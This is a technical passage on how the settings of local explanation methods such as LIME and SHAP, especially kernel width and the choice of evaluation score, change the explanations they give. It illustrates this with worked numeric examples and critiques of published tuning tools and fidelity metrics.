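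Suppose a model's output depends on one feature as f(t) = t³ − t, where t is the feature's value minus its value at the record. At the record, t = 0 and the slope is −1, so a small increase in the feature lowers the output. Farther from the record, the cubic term dominates and the output rises steeply as the feature increases.

To keep the arithmetic simple, replace the smooth kernel with a window of half-width h and draw samples evenly inside it. The slope of the best-fitting line is

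$$\frac{E[t\,f(t)]}{E[t^2]}=\frac{h^4/5-h^2/3}{h^2/3}=-1+0.6h^2$$

which changes sign near h = 1.29.

Real models are seldom this smooth. Stadler and colleagues expect the surfaces of complex models to be ragged, with the output jumping about as the input changes slightly. Suppose these jumps add variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the output, whatever the window. With 100 samples, the jumps alone give the slope a standard error of 0.5/(10 × h/√3), or about 0.087/h. The curve's own bend adds an error of about 0.032h², because the line tilts differently depending on where the samples fall. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squares:

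| Half-width h | Fitted slope | Error from the jumps | Error from the bend | Combined standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.98 | 0.43 | 0.001 | 0.43 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

On average, the narrow window gives nearly the right local slope, but a single run could easily return −0.5 or −1.4. The widest window's estimate varies only about a third as much between runs. It correctly describes the general trend between −2 and 2, but its sign is opposite to that of the local slope, so using it to predict the effect of a small change would give the wrong direction.

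The narrow window is unsteady here because the surface is ragged. Without the jumps, only the error from the bend would remain, and the narrow window would be both closer to the local slope and steadier. Fidelity and stability conflict if the model is ragged at small scales, or if most of the explainer's samples fall outside the neighbourhood.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, found a similar change of sign in a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. They drew samples inside a circle around one point and fitted a simple classifier to the network's outputs. One feature's coefficient was positive in the largest circle and negative in smaller ones. They refitted the classifier 500 times at each radius, and the average coefficient still changed from negative to positive as the radius grew, so sampling error doesn't explain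 the change.

Width can also change which features appear in an explanation. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) built artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divides the records into six groups, and a different set of three features determines the outcome in each group. When LIME was applied to a random forest trained on these data, it mostly picked the features that divide the groups. Drawing the copies ten times closer to a record in one group let LIME recover much more of that group's three features. Both results describe the forest, but the wide sample shows which features separate the groups, while the narrow sample shows which features matter within a group.

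### Searching for a width with OptiLIME

OptiLIME automates the compromise. Visani and colleagues assume that a wider kernel lowers fidelity, because a straight line fits a larger piece of a curved surface less well, and that it raises stability, because widely spread points pin down a slope better. If both hold, the best width is the largest one that is still faithful enough. The procedure has four steps:

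1. The user sets a required fidelity, as a value of R².
2. The software runs LIME at several random widths and records the R² of each fit.
3. It scores each width by how close its R² comes to the requirement. If the requirement is 0.9, a fit of 0.85 scores 0.85, and a fit of 0.95 also scores 0.85, because its kernel is narrower than necessary.
4. A search method called Bayesian optimisation uses these scores to choose further widths to try, and returns the one with the highest score.

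Two further indices measure stability at the chosen width. One shows whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other shows whether their coefficients agree statistically.

Visani and colleagues first tested the idea on a wavy curve with one feature. R² fell and stability rose as the kernel widened, and a search of 60 evaluations that required an R² of 0.9 gave a width near 0.3. They then trained a large collection of decision trees on NHANES I, a medical dataset with 79 features on 14,407 people, to predict the risk of death over twenty years. They explained the predictions for two randomly chosen people, again requiring an R² of 0.9. In these explanations, one more year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 points for a 49-year-old. Each search took about two minutes on a laptop.

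The explanation for the 49-year-old needed a narrower kernel to reach 0.9, probably because the model curves more sharply near that person, and its stability indices were low. OptiLIME finds the most stable width that meets the requirement, but the explanation may still be unstable at that width. Visani and colleagues suggest that users who want more stable results rerun the search with a lower requirement. The different widths also make the two people harder to compare, since part of the gap between 3.56 and 0.79 may come from averaging over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

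The user now chooses the required R² instead of the width, and Visani and colleagues say only that 0.9 is a reasonable level. The smooth cubic shows how much the slope can depend on this choice. Requiring 0.9 gives a half-width of 0.85 and a slope of −0.57. If the user accepts 0.8, a half-width of 0.94 meets the requirement exactly, with a slope of −0.47. As the window widens further, R² falls to zero at a half-width of 1.29, where the best line is flat, and then climbs towards 0.84. It reaches 0.8 again at a half-width of 3.62, where the slope is +6.9, and every wider window also meets the requirement. OptiLIME's scoring rule gives 0.94 and 3.62 the same score because both match the required R² exactly.

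For the cubic, fidelity does not fall steadily as the kernel widens, and Gaudel and colleagues found that the same can happen with real models. With the jumps included, R² is only 0.05 at h = 0.2, because most of the variation in that window comes from the jumps, which no line can reproduce. At h = 2 it is 0.60. Fidelity and stability both favour the wider of these two windows, even though its slope gives the wrong sign for the effect of a small change.

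### Prior knowledge

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, reduce the influence of the width by mixing LIME's estimate with prior knowledge about the coefficients. In the simplest case, with one feature and equal weights, the result is

$$\frac{\lambda\,\mu_0+\alpha w n\,\hat\beta}{\lambda+\alpha w n}$$

where μ₀ is the prior value and β̂ is LIME's estimate from n copies, each with weight w. The user's confidence in the prior is λ, and α measures how precisely the line fits. The prior value doesn't depend on the kernel, so the larger its share, the less the result changes with the width. A narrow kernel makes w small, which gives the prior more influence exactly where LIME has the least information.

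To test this, Zhao and colleagues drew 5,000 pairs of widths from a plausible range and compared the change in the explanation with the distance between the widths. BayLIME was clearly less sensitive than LIME when it had an informative prior, and about as sensitive when it had none. However, the priors in this test were averages of earlier LIME explanations for similar records, and those explanations also required someone to choose a kernel width.

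An incorrect prior would have reduced the sensitivity just as much. In the cubic example, widening the window from h = 1 to h = 2 moves the slope from −0.4 to 1.4. Averaging each slope equally with a prior of −1 gives −0.7 and 0.2, and a prior of +1 gives 0.3 and 1.2. Both priors halve the change in slope from 1.8 to 0.9, although only the negative one has the right local sign. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad".

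A prior from an independent source can add real information. Zhao and colleagues tested BayLIME on image classifiers with a planted trigger, a small patch that causes a wrong answer, and took the prior from a separate detection tool. On one network, the tool's output missed the trigger completely, yet BayLIME's overlap with the trigger was 0.41, slightly better than LIME's 0.39. This supports using good evidence when it exists, but the trade-off between fidelity and stability remains, and the prior hides part of it.

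### Sampling inside the neighbourhood

LIME's default kernel width for images is 0.25. If an image has twenty segments, a copy with one segment removed gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a copy with half of them removed gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. LIME removes each segment with a probability of one half, so almost every copy it draws has too little weight to be useful. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) avoids this by building the kernel into the sampling rule, so it draws nearby copies more often and weights all copies equally.

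GLIME-Binomial keeps LIME's on/off switches and estimates the same quantity as LIME. GLIME-Gauss adds small random amounts to the image itself instead of removing whole segments, so it estimates a different quantity. At the default width, LIME's lists of the twenty most important segments overlapped by only about 0.4 on average between runs, even with more than 2,000 copies. Tan and colleagues report that both versions of GLIME were stable with 200 to 400 copies.

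For GLIME-Binomial, that result is hard to interpret. According to the published formula, each switch is off with a probability of 1/(1 + e^{1/σ²}), or about one in nine million at σ = 0.25. If an image had twenty segments, all 400 copies would almost certainly be unaltered. The explanation would be the same every time because it contained no information about any segment. GLIME-Gauss does not have this problem, since every copy differs a little from the original.

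Gaudel and colleagues' method, s-LIME, also samples inside the neighbourhood. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the model's gradient, if the model has one. On rearrest data, with each method at its best width, the average R² for a small neural network was 0.31 with LIME and 0.79 with s-LIME. For a random forest, it was 0.30 with both. A forest's output is a set of flat steps, so its slope is zero in a small enough neighbourhood.

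Local sampling therefore removes the trade-off for smooth models, where a narrow neighbourhood can be both faithful and steady. For ragged models, it only reduces the number of samples needed for a steady explanation. The ragged cubic already has every sample inside its window, and it still needs 10,000 samples instead of 100 to bring the standard error at h = 0.2 down to 0.04. GLIME doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood should be in either case. Tan and colleagues leave that choice to the user, and warn that σ is not the radius at which the explanation is most faithful. In their tests, fidelity tended to peak at larger radii, and the best radius depended on the shape of the sampling distribution.

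### Designed experiments

Stadler and colleagues reduce the number of copies by choosing where to put them. They use the statistical design of experiments, which plans measurements so that each one gives as much information as possible. For a line through one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the record, because points very close to the record give little information about the slope and points far away have almost no weight. Green LIME places its samples around these two points, with a little random scatter to capture the average behaviour of a ragged surface as well.

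The researchers tested Green LIME on a wavy curve from the OptiLIME paper at eleven evenly spaced points, with ten samples per explanation and 100 runs at each point. Its average error was smaller than LIME's at ten of the points and about 35 per cent larger at the eleventh, on the edge of the data. They also measured the correlation between the fitted line and the model. With one feature, the line affects this correlation only through the sign of its slope. At the point with the narrowest kernel, the average correlation was 0.96 for Green LIME and 0.39 for LIME, which implies that LIME got the sign wrong in roughly three runs out of ten.

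This reduces the number of model runs a narrow kernel needs, but it doesn't help a user choose the width. Stadler and colleagues say that choosing the width is "not subject of this article", and they took their widths from OptiLIME's search. They acknowledge that this search is inefficient because it runs LIME repeatedly, and that it would be unsuitable for a model that takes a lot of computation to run. A user who needs Green LIME to save model runs would have to find the width some other way.

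The borrowed widths also vary along this one curve, from 0.01 to 0.29. The narrowest is at x = 5, close to a trough. A straight line explains little of the variation around a trough unless the window is tiny, so a fixed R² requirement forces the kernel to shrink there, regardless of how far anyone might want to move from x = 5.

### Why neither score can choose the width

With unlimited computation, every width would be perfectly stable, but the cubic's slope would still be −0.98 in one window and 1.40 in another. Stability can show that a user needs more samples, or that a certain width needs more computation than they have, but it gives no reason to prefer one perfectly computed answer to another.

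A constant explanation is also perfectly stable. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same point about a related measure, which compares the explanations of similar records. LIME at a width of 0.1 on the wine data comes close to a constant explanation, since a row of zeros hardly varies between runs.

Fidelity at least measures how well the explanation matches the model, and there is some evidence for using it to choose the width. Gaudel and colleagues tested models simple enough to reveal which features they used. The explanation generally recovered those features best at the width with the highest R². This supports using R² to find features that a model uses anywhere. The support is weaker when different features matter at different distances, as in Zhang and colleagues' tree, because the right list of features then depends on the distance.

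To compute R², a user has to choose which copies to include and how much each one counts. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) makes this choice explicit by measuring fidelity inside a sphere around the record, and LIME's score changes with the sphere's radius. OptiLIME scores the fit at each width on that width's own neighbourhood, so the R² values for two widths aren't comparable. Using one fixed neighbourhood for every width would make them comparable, but somebody would have to choose that neighbourhood. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out an explanation that is accurate in every neighbourhood, unless the model is as simple as its explanation.

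Newer measures of fidelity have the same gap. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) uses one that a loan applicant could understand. Suppose the explanation for an approval is a high income and a low level of debt. Its error is the share of other applicants with the same two characteristics whom the model would refuse. The paper proves that this error is at most (1 + e^{−σ})ᵏ times an ordinary fidelity error, where k is the number of features in the explanation and a larger σ means a narrower neighbourhood. For two features, the factor falls from 4 at σ = 0 to about 1.3 at σ = 2. A narrower neighbourhood therefore gives a tighter guarantee, but about a group in which distant applicants count for less, and the user still has to choose σ.

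In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) avoid choosing a kernel width by defining regions from the model's behaviour. They group records for which the same features matter and give each record the average importances of its group. This worked well on an artificial model that uses one pair of features when a switch is negative and another pair when it is positive. But the result depends on how they measure importance. For a model in which one feature reverses the effect of another, their usual measure is identical on both sides of the reversal, so it can't separate the two sides. They advise choosing the measure to suit the context and goals of the analysis.

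### When the purpose fixes the width

A kernel width is easiest to defend when someone can say which changes to the input they care about. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that explanations don't determine by themselves what is being claimed about a model, so their purpose and use have to determine it. For a local explanation, much of that claim is the range over which the explanation is supposed to hold.

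Suppose the declined applicant could realistically cut utilisation from 0.8 to as low as 0.5, but can't undo the missed payment. The lender should then vary utilisation evenly between 0.5 and 0.8 and keep the missed payment in every copy. The fitted slope is exactly 5, so a cut of 0.3 gives a fall of 1.5, the same as the lender finds by running the model at 0.5. If half the copies had no missed payment, the fitted slope for utilisation would be only 3.5.

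An ordinary kernel suits this purpose badly because it extends equally in both directions, although the applicant doesn't want to borrow more, and it applies one width to every feature. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest a different radius for each feature, based on the user's needs. Sampling evenly over the stated range is simpler still because it avoids converting the range into a value of σ.

Other purposes can also determine a range. A developer who worries that small errors in reported income could change a decision should use the typical size of those errors. A bank that wants to know how a model treats applicants across a whole income bracket should use the width of the bracket. The two explanations may differ, even in sign, without either being wrong.

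Once the user has chosen a range that suits the purpose, a low R² is a warning that a straight line describes the model poorly there. Narrowing the range until the line fits would answer a different question. For the smooth cubic between −2 and 2, R² is 0.64, and a plot of the curve would be less misleading than a slope of 1.4. Another option is a more flexible local model. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposes HF-LIME, which had a lower error than LIME on diabetes and wine data. The paper's main comparison keeps LIME's default width, so a user would still need to supply the range. A curved explanation is also harder to read than one number per feature.

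The question "why was I declined?" doesn't specify a range of inputs, so it doesn't determine a kernel width. The lender can ask what the applicant might be able to change, or it can compare the applicant with people who were approved, which requires a reference group instead of a width.

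## Tuning settings by computed quality scores

Asking people what they need an explanation for takes time, so a developer who has to explain thousands of predictions may prefer to let software choose the settings, as it already does for predictive models. The developer picks one or more proxy scores, which are computable measures such as fidelity that replace the missing correct answer, and gives each a weight. A search then tries configurations until the weighted total stops improving. OptiLIME does this for a single setting, the kernel width. Other tools tune several settings at once and also choose between explainers.

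These searches are good at finding high-scoring configurations, but the scores have their own settings, and no correct answer exists for tuning those either.

### AutoXAI

Cugny, Aligon and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Choose You?*, introduced a tool called AutoXAI. Their running example is a physician who wants to know why a neural network predicts that a patient's diabetes will get worse. The tool works in five steps:

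1. The user picks a question from a list, such as "why this prediction?", and a form of answer, such as one number per feature. The software keeps the explainers that fit, here LIME and Kernel SHAP, and the scores that apply to them.
2. The user gives each score a weight.
3. For each explainer, a Bayesian optimisation routine proposes a configuration.
4. The software runs the explainer with that configuration, computes the scores and combines them into a total.
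5. The total goes back to the optimiser, which proposes another configuration. After 25 rounds, the software ranks the results.

The total is

$$A=\frac{1}{c}\sum_{q=1}^{c}w_q\,s_q$$

where c is the number of scores, w is the weight of each and s is its value after rescaling. The physician's example uses three scores. Robustness measures how much the explanation changes when the patient's record changes slightly. Fidelity compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change when the software adds noise to the record. Brevity counts the features in the explanation. Their weights are 1, 2 and 0.5.

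On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, LIME had the three best results that Cugny and colleagues list:

| Features shown | Altered copies | Robustness | Fidelity | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,656 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| 3 | 8,782 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| 5 | 5,392 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |

The best SHAP configuration scored −0.287. The gap between the two explainers was much smaller on a second diabetes dataset, where LIME scored 1.412 and SHAP scored 1.282.

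The top-ranked explanation in the table shows the physician a single feature, and it ranks first only because of the brevity weight. If that weight fell from 0.5 to just below 0.48, the explanation with three features would rank first, and below about 0.22 the one with five would. Choosing 0.5 over 0.45 would be hard to justify. Cugny and colleagues accept that the right length is subjective and advise the physician to look at explanations of several lengths.

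AutoXAI rescales each score using the results it has already computed, which makes the weights harder to interpret. For example, the effect of giving fidelity double weight depends on which configurations the search has tried.

The search also did not tune the most important settings, the kernel width and the background data. It tuned the number of features and the number of copies for both LIME and SHAP, and for SHAP it also tuned the rule for dropping minor features. Extra copies only reduce estimation error, so a precise optimum such as 3,656 copies probably reflects noise in the scores.

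### Three tools from 2025

PnPXAI is a more general tool that handles images, text and time series as well as tables. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) set it to try every combination on a list of settings and keep the one that scores best on a single fidelity measure. They tested it with 14 explainers on a network that detects tumours in liver scans, and compared the heatmaps with medical institutions' outlines of the liver and its tumours. Tuning improved the match for most explainers, with the largest gains for LIME and Kernel SHAP.

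This is better evidence than a higher fidelity score, because the search never used the outlines. But Kim and colleagues counted healthy liver tissue as correct along with the tumours, so a heatmap spread over the whole liver could score well regardless of what the network had relied on. They also surveyed 31 developers and researchers, who gave the tuning feature an average of 3.94 out of 5. These ratings measure satisfaction with the tool, not whether it picked good settings.

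*o-MEGA* (Kriš, Kopčan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a model that matches social media posts with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. Half of the total score is fidelity, and the other half is plausibility, meaning agreement with the words that human annotators marked in 512 matched pairs. Occlusion, which hides short stretches of text and measures how the output changes, scored highest of the eleven explainers, at 0.819.

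Fidelity had little influence on that ranking because it ranged only from 0.927 to 0.967 across the eleven explainers, while plausibility ranged from 0.354 to 0.675. A gradient-based version of SHAP would have ranked first on fidelity alone. Rewarding plausibility carries the same risk as choosing settings by eye, since both favour explanations that match what a person would point to.

The winning method also depended on how the search handled the two halves. An exhaustive search picked saliency, which uses the plain gradient, when Kriš and colleagues added the halves into one total, but picked occlusion when they treated them as separate goals. The search could choose only from values the researchers had listed, which for LIME were 80 or 90 copies and a kernel width of 450 or 750.

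The third tool, *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025), tunes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for the output backwards through a network, one layer at a time. It uses an evolutionary search to set a number in LRP's rule separately for each layer. The search used 64 images and optimised fidelity, sparseness (concentration on few pixels) or sensitivity to small changes in the image. The best tuned version had lower sensitivity than a standard version of LRP (0.27 against 1.16) and higher sparseness (0.67 against 0.49).

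The reported rise in fidelity from 0.09 to 1.46 is harder to accept, because the paper defines fidelity as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1. LIME averaged 2.24 on the same measure, although the paper describes the tuned method as better than the others on every score. The tuned version also uses a different LRP rule from the standard one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. With another rule, the tuned version had a fidelity of only 0.06.

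When Zhang and colleagues tuned for sparseness, the heatmaps traced the outlines of objects, and when they tuned for fidelity or sensitivity, the heatmaps covered broader regions. Only the tuning goal changed, not the network, so the simpler reading is that the heatmaps became concentrated because the sparseness score rewarded concentration. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the outlines may also reveal how the network recognises objects.

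### How a fidelity score works

Most fidelity scores come from removing features one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and running the model after each removal. If the explanation has found the features the model relies on, the output should fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve of outputs.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish "comprehensiveness", the drop when the top features are removed, from "sufficiency", the drop when only the top features remain. They warn that researchers use the name "faithfulness" for several such measures that are not equivalent.

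As with SHAP, removing a feature means replacing its value. With the lender's model, r = 2u + d + 3ud, and replacement values of zero, removing utilisation first takes the declined applicant's score from 5.0 to 1.0, while removing the missed payment first takes it only to 1.6. An explanation that ranks utilisation first therefore gets the better fidelity score. Other replacement values can reverse this:

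| Replacement values | Score after removing utilisation | Score after removing the missed payment | Better first feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0, d = 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | utilisation |
| u = 0.2, d = 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | missed payment |
| u = 0.6, d = 0 | 4.0 | 1.6 | missed payment |
| u = 0.2, d = 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 | utilisation |

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, found the same kind of reversal in image networks. They describe four settings that the user of a fidelity score has to choose. The first is what to put in place of removed pixels, which may be zero, random noise or a blurred copy of the image. Zero is a poor choice for images with a black background, where it may change nothing. The second is the number of pixels to remove at each step. Removing small patches requires many runs of the model, while removing large ones gives a coarse curve. The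 third is whether to normalise the attributions, and the fourth is whether to summarise the curve by its area or by a correlation.

They compared three explainers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Changing only the replacement changed which explainer was best (lower is better):

| Explainer | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

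Researchers commonly use both replacements, so either column could appear in a paper without raising questions.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then deliberately searched for settings that would make a given explainer look good. They searched 18 combinations (three patch sizes, three replacements, and normalisation on or off) on four image datasets. On chest X-rays, they could make any of the three explainers come first. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, saliency stayed first in every result they report, but its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 points to less than half a point.

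They also searched for the settings that gave each explainer its best score. LRP's score on MNIST improved from 25.20 to 7.86. Part of that gain may come from adding up fewer steps, because the scores appear to be sums over the steps and larger patches mean fewer steps. Comparisons between explainers at the same settings, such as those in the MNIST table, don't have this problem.

### Ranking across all the settings

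As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the explainers under every combination of settings and averaging the ranks. An explainer that does well under only one unusual combination then gains little from it. In their results, LRP had the best average rank (0.29, where lower is better), followed by Kernel SHAP (0.31) and saliency (0.41).

That order is surprising because saliency has the best score in 12 of the 16 comparisons that the paper prints for its standard and manipulated settings. Those comparisons are a selected sample, so saliency could still have done badly in the rest. But some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. With three explainers, a rank can only be 0, 0.33 or 0.67, yet the paper reports that LRP's rank on ImageNet averages 0.26 and doesn't vary between settings. On a set of clothing images, the paper ranks LRP second under every combination, although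 LRP came last under the standard one. The published ranking is therefore weak evidence that the remedy works.

The result also depends on which combinations someone chooses to include, since each one counts equally, and better arithmetic wouldn't remove this limit. In the lender's table, two sets of replacement values favour utilisation and two favour the missed payment. Adding one more reference with a clean record and moderate utilisation would put the missed payment ahead. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which explainers are compared.

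Averaging ranks is still better than reporting one combination, but showing the rank under each combination is better than either, because readers can then see whether an explainer usually ranks in the middle or alternates between first and last.

### Scores that favour their own baseline

Tuning by fidelity is circular in the lender's table because the fidelity score favours the same feature as the Shapley values when its replacement matches their baseline. With zero for both, the Shapley values were 2.8 for utilisation and 2.2 for the missed payment, and the score also favours utilisation. With (0.2, 0) for both, the values were 2.1 and 2.5, and the score favours the missed payment. The other two rows show the same agreement.

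With two features, this has to happen, because the difference between the two Shapley values always equals the difference between the two scores in the table. For the zero baseline, 2.8 − 2.2 and 1.6 − 1.0 are both 0.6. A lender who used this fidelity score to tune SHAP's baseline would therefore never find one that scored higher than the baseline already built into the score. With more features the match is looser, but the same bias remains.

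Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, make a more general argument. Many fidelity scores create artificial records z near the real record x, use the attributions I to predict the model's output for each one, and add up the errors:

$$\sum_{z}F\bigl(m(z),\;m(x)+I\cdot(z-x)\bigr)$$

Here m is the model and F measures the error. Some set of attributions minimises this sum, and a procedure that finds it is itself an explainer. By definition, no other explainer can get a better score. Depending on how the user creates the artificial records and defines F, that explainer is a form of LIME, the plain gradient or SHAP. Comparing explainers on such a score therefore mostly measures which one uses a neighbourhood and a loss closest to those used in the score.

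In the follow-up *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) add that a user can define one popular score so that it matches SHAP or LIME exactly and gives that explainer a perfect result. Sarpong and Commey also mention that some researchers score explanations by the adding-up check, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients pass by construction.

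*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and optimises the removal score directly to produce a ranking of features. The paper evaluates the results with two kinds of replacement because the choice of replacement might affect the results. This is a sensible precaution, since a method that maximises a score will also fit any arbitrary choices built into that score.

The circularity is harmless if the user has chosen the baseline for another reason. If the lender has decided to compare applicants with (0.2, 0), it can use a removal score that replaces features with those same values to check whether a fast approximation ranks the features correctly. The score then measures estimation error, and it is meant to share the explanation's baseline.

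### AXE

Rawal and colleagues designed a score called AXE that needs no artificial records. For each real record, it takes the n features with the largest attributions and finds the k other records most similar on those features. The explanation passes if the model's predictions for most of those k records match its prediction for the original record. The AXE score is the share of records whose explanations pass.

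AXE was tested on models built to deceive explainers. Each model uses a protected trait, such as race or sex, to make decisions about real people, but behaves differently on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP create. The explainers then name a harmless feature instead of the trait. In all ten tests, AXE gave a higher score to explanations that named the trait. Two scores based on changing the inputs failed to do so in three and seven of the tests, respectively. One likely reason is that they also run the model on artificial records, where its behavior changes.

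This advantage depends on the assumption that if a feature predicts the model's decisions, the model uses it, because AXE has access only to the model's predictions on the records in the dataset. Suppose the lender's data also include a debt-collection flag that the model doesn't use, and that the flag is 1 for exactly the applicants with a missed payment. An explanation that names the flag would get the same AXE score as one that names the missed payment, even though the flag would be a false reason in a denial notice.

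Rawal and colleagues defend this reliance on real records on the principle that an explanation should not depend on how a model treats unrealistic inputs. That is reasonable for someone who wants to predict the model's decisions. It is less suitable for an auditor who needs to know whether a model uses race itself or a close proxy, because AXE can't distinguish between two models that agree on every record.

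AXE also uses only the size of each attribution, so reversing every sign would not change the score, even though a missed payment would then appear to have helped the applicant. The score can mislead when one outcome is more common than the other. If a lender approves 80 per cent of applicants, a useless feature with a large k will predict "approved" for everyone and match the model 80 per cent of the time. A score of 0.8 would then be no evidence of a good explanation, although Rawal and colleagues describe 0.5 as the typical value for an uninformative one.

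The values of n and k are also settings. Rawal and colleagues found that results for k = 1, 3, 5 and 9 broadly agreed, and they suggest averaging over n. The score can be coarse for a single record. In one diabetes prediction with k = 5, SHAP scored 1.0 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.8, a difference of one neighbour.

### Choosing the trade-off directly

AutoXAI assumes that changing an explainer's settings trades one property for another. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, show that it often doesn't. They varied the neighbourhood size in LIME and SmoothGrad and measured faithfulness, meaning closeness to the model's gradient, and robustness, meaning similarity between the explanations of different inputs. For an exponential function, some settings were worse than others on both measures. For a cubic function, widening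 SmoothGrad's neighbourhood made its explanations less faithful but no more robust.

Their alternative skips the explainer and computes the attributions that give the best weighted total. For a fixed set of inputs, with faithfulness and robustness only, it minimises

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\lVert w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\rVert^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,n'}S_{nn'}\lVert w_n-w_{n'}\rVert^2$$

where w is the explanation for each input, ∇f is the model's gradient there, and S says how similar two inputs are. The user sets the two weights λ.

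The lender's model illustrates the effect of the weights. Its slope for utilisation is 5 for an applicant with a missed payment and 2 for one without. For one applicant of each kind, with S set to 1 for the pair, the explanations give 5 and 2 if only faithfulness counts. With weights of 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.2 for robustness, they give 4.25 and 2.75. Both values approach 3.5 as the weight on robustness grows relative to the weight on faithfulness.

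People can now debate the weights knowing what each choice would produce. The declined applicant who wants to know how much paying down debt would help needs the 5, because 4.25 would understate the effect. A manager who wants one rough figure for all customers might prefer 3.5. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people did better with faithful explanations when auditing a model for compliance, and with robust ones when reasoning about "what if" questions.

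The method makes the choice of weights visible, but the user also makes choices through the definitions of faithfulness and robustness. Tadesse and colleagues list two definitions of each, and the user also has to choose S, which determines whose explanations should resemble each other. Defining faithfulness as closeness to the gradient already commits the user to a very small neighbourhood.

### Whether the scores predict usefulness

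A proxy score might still be worth optimising if explanations with higher scores helped people more. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in missing features, including fixed baselines, averages over data and comparisons with "what if" examples. They trained networks to produce all eight kinds of attribution in the same way, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

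Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, then completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets, deciding whether each case was risky. They saw the model's score either with one of the explanations, all shown in the same layout, or with no explanation. The researchers recorded whether each decision was right, how long it took, how confident the reviewer was and how clear the explanation seemed.

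No version of the Shapley value made decisions more accurate, but explanations made reviewers more confident. Fidelity and sparseness poorly predicted which explanations people found clear or which increased their confidence. No version did best on every computed score.

This is strong evidence against using the scores as a substitute for testing with people. It is weaker evidence on whether the scores measure fidelity, because an explanation can describe a model accurately without helping an analyst spot fraud. No version improved accuracy, so there was also no improvement for the scores to predict. The rise in confidence is a reason to be cautious about the other common measure of success, asking users whether they like the explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that people will trust a model more without making better decisions.

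Even a perfect measure of correctness might not do better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people on artificial data in which the right explanation was known. Participants saw explanations that were 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent correct and tried to predict the decisions of a simulated AI. Some of the differences in correctness did not affect how well people predicted. A tuning tool that raises fidelity by a few points may therefore have no effect that a user would notice.

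Combining several scores, as AutoXAI does, doesn't reliably help. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) studied "what if" explanations and found that computed scores agreed only weakly with people's ratings. Statistical models that predicted the ratings from several scores often got worse when given more scores. Counterfactual explanations differ from feature attributions, but the result is a reason to doubt weighted totals in general.

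Language models can also judge explanations, but they may reward consistency rather than faithfulness. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models rated SHAP and LIME explanations for faithfulness. Their ratings correlated strongly with measures of how similar the explanations stayed when the input changed slightly, and less strongly with a score based on removing features.

### Excluding bad configurations

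A score is more reliable for rejecting bad configurations, which show up as large failures, than for picking the best one, which depends on small differences that are the most likely to change with the replacement value or the weights. Suppose the lender's data include an account number that the model ignores, and one configuration ranks it as the top feature. Removing the account number leaves the applicant's score at 5.0 whatever the replacement value, so no settings for the fidelity score can make that ranking look good. The order of utilisation and missed payment, however, depends entirely on those settings.

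The lender should test the score before relying on it. A simple test is to include an explainer that assigns attributions at random. When Rawal and colleagues did this, the random explainer ranked particularly high on the two scores based on changing the inputs. A score that ranks random attributions so high can't be used to rule out any explanation.

If the score passes, the lender can compute it with several replacement values that suit its purpose and drop any configuration that does not beat a random explanation with any of them. That threshold is easier to defend than a weight of 0.5 for brevity, because a random explanation serves nobody's purpose. Several configurations will usually remain. All eleven explainers in the fact-checking study probably would, since their fidelity scores were above 0.92. The lender must then choose among the remaining configurations by the comparison each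 one makes, and a difference of 0.01 in fidelity is no reason to override that choice.

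## Testing whether a conclusion survives other settings

The lender may still have several configurations left after excluding those it can't defend. It can run the explainer with all of them, instead of choosing one, and see which conclusions hold every time. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. It doesn't require a correct explanation because it only compares the configurations' results with each other.

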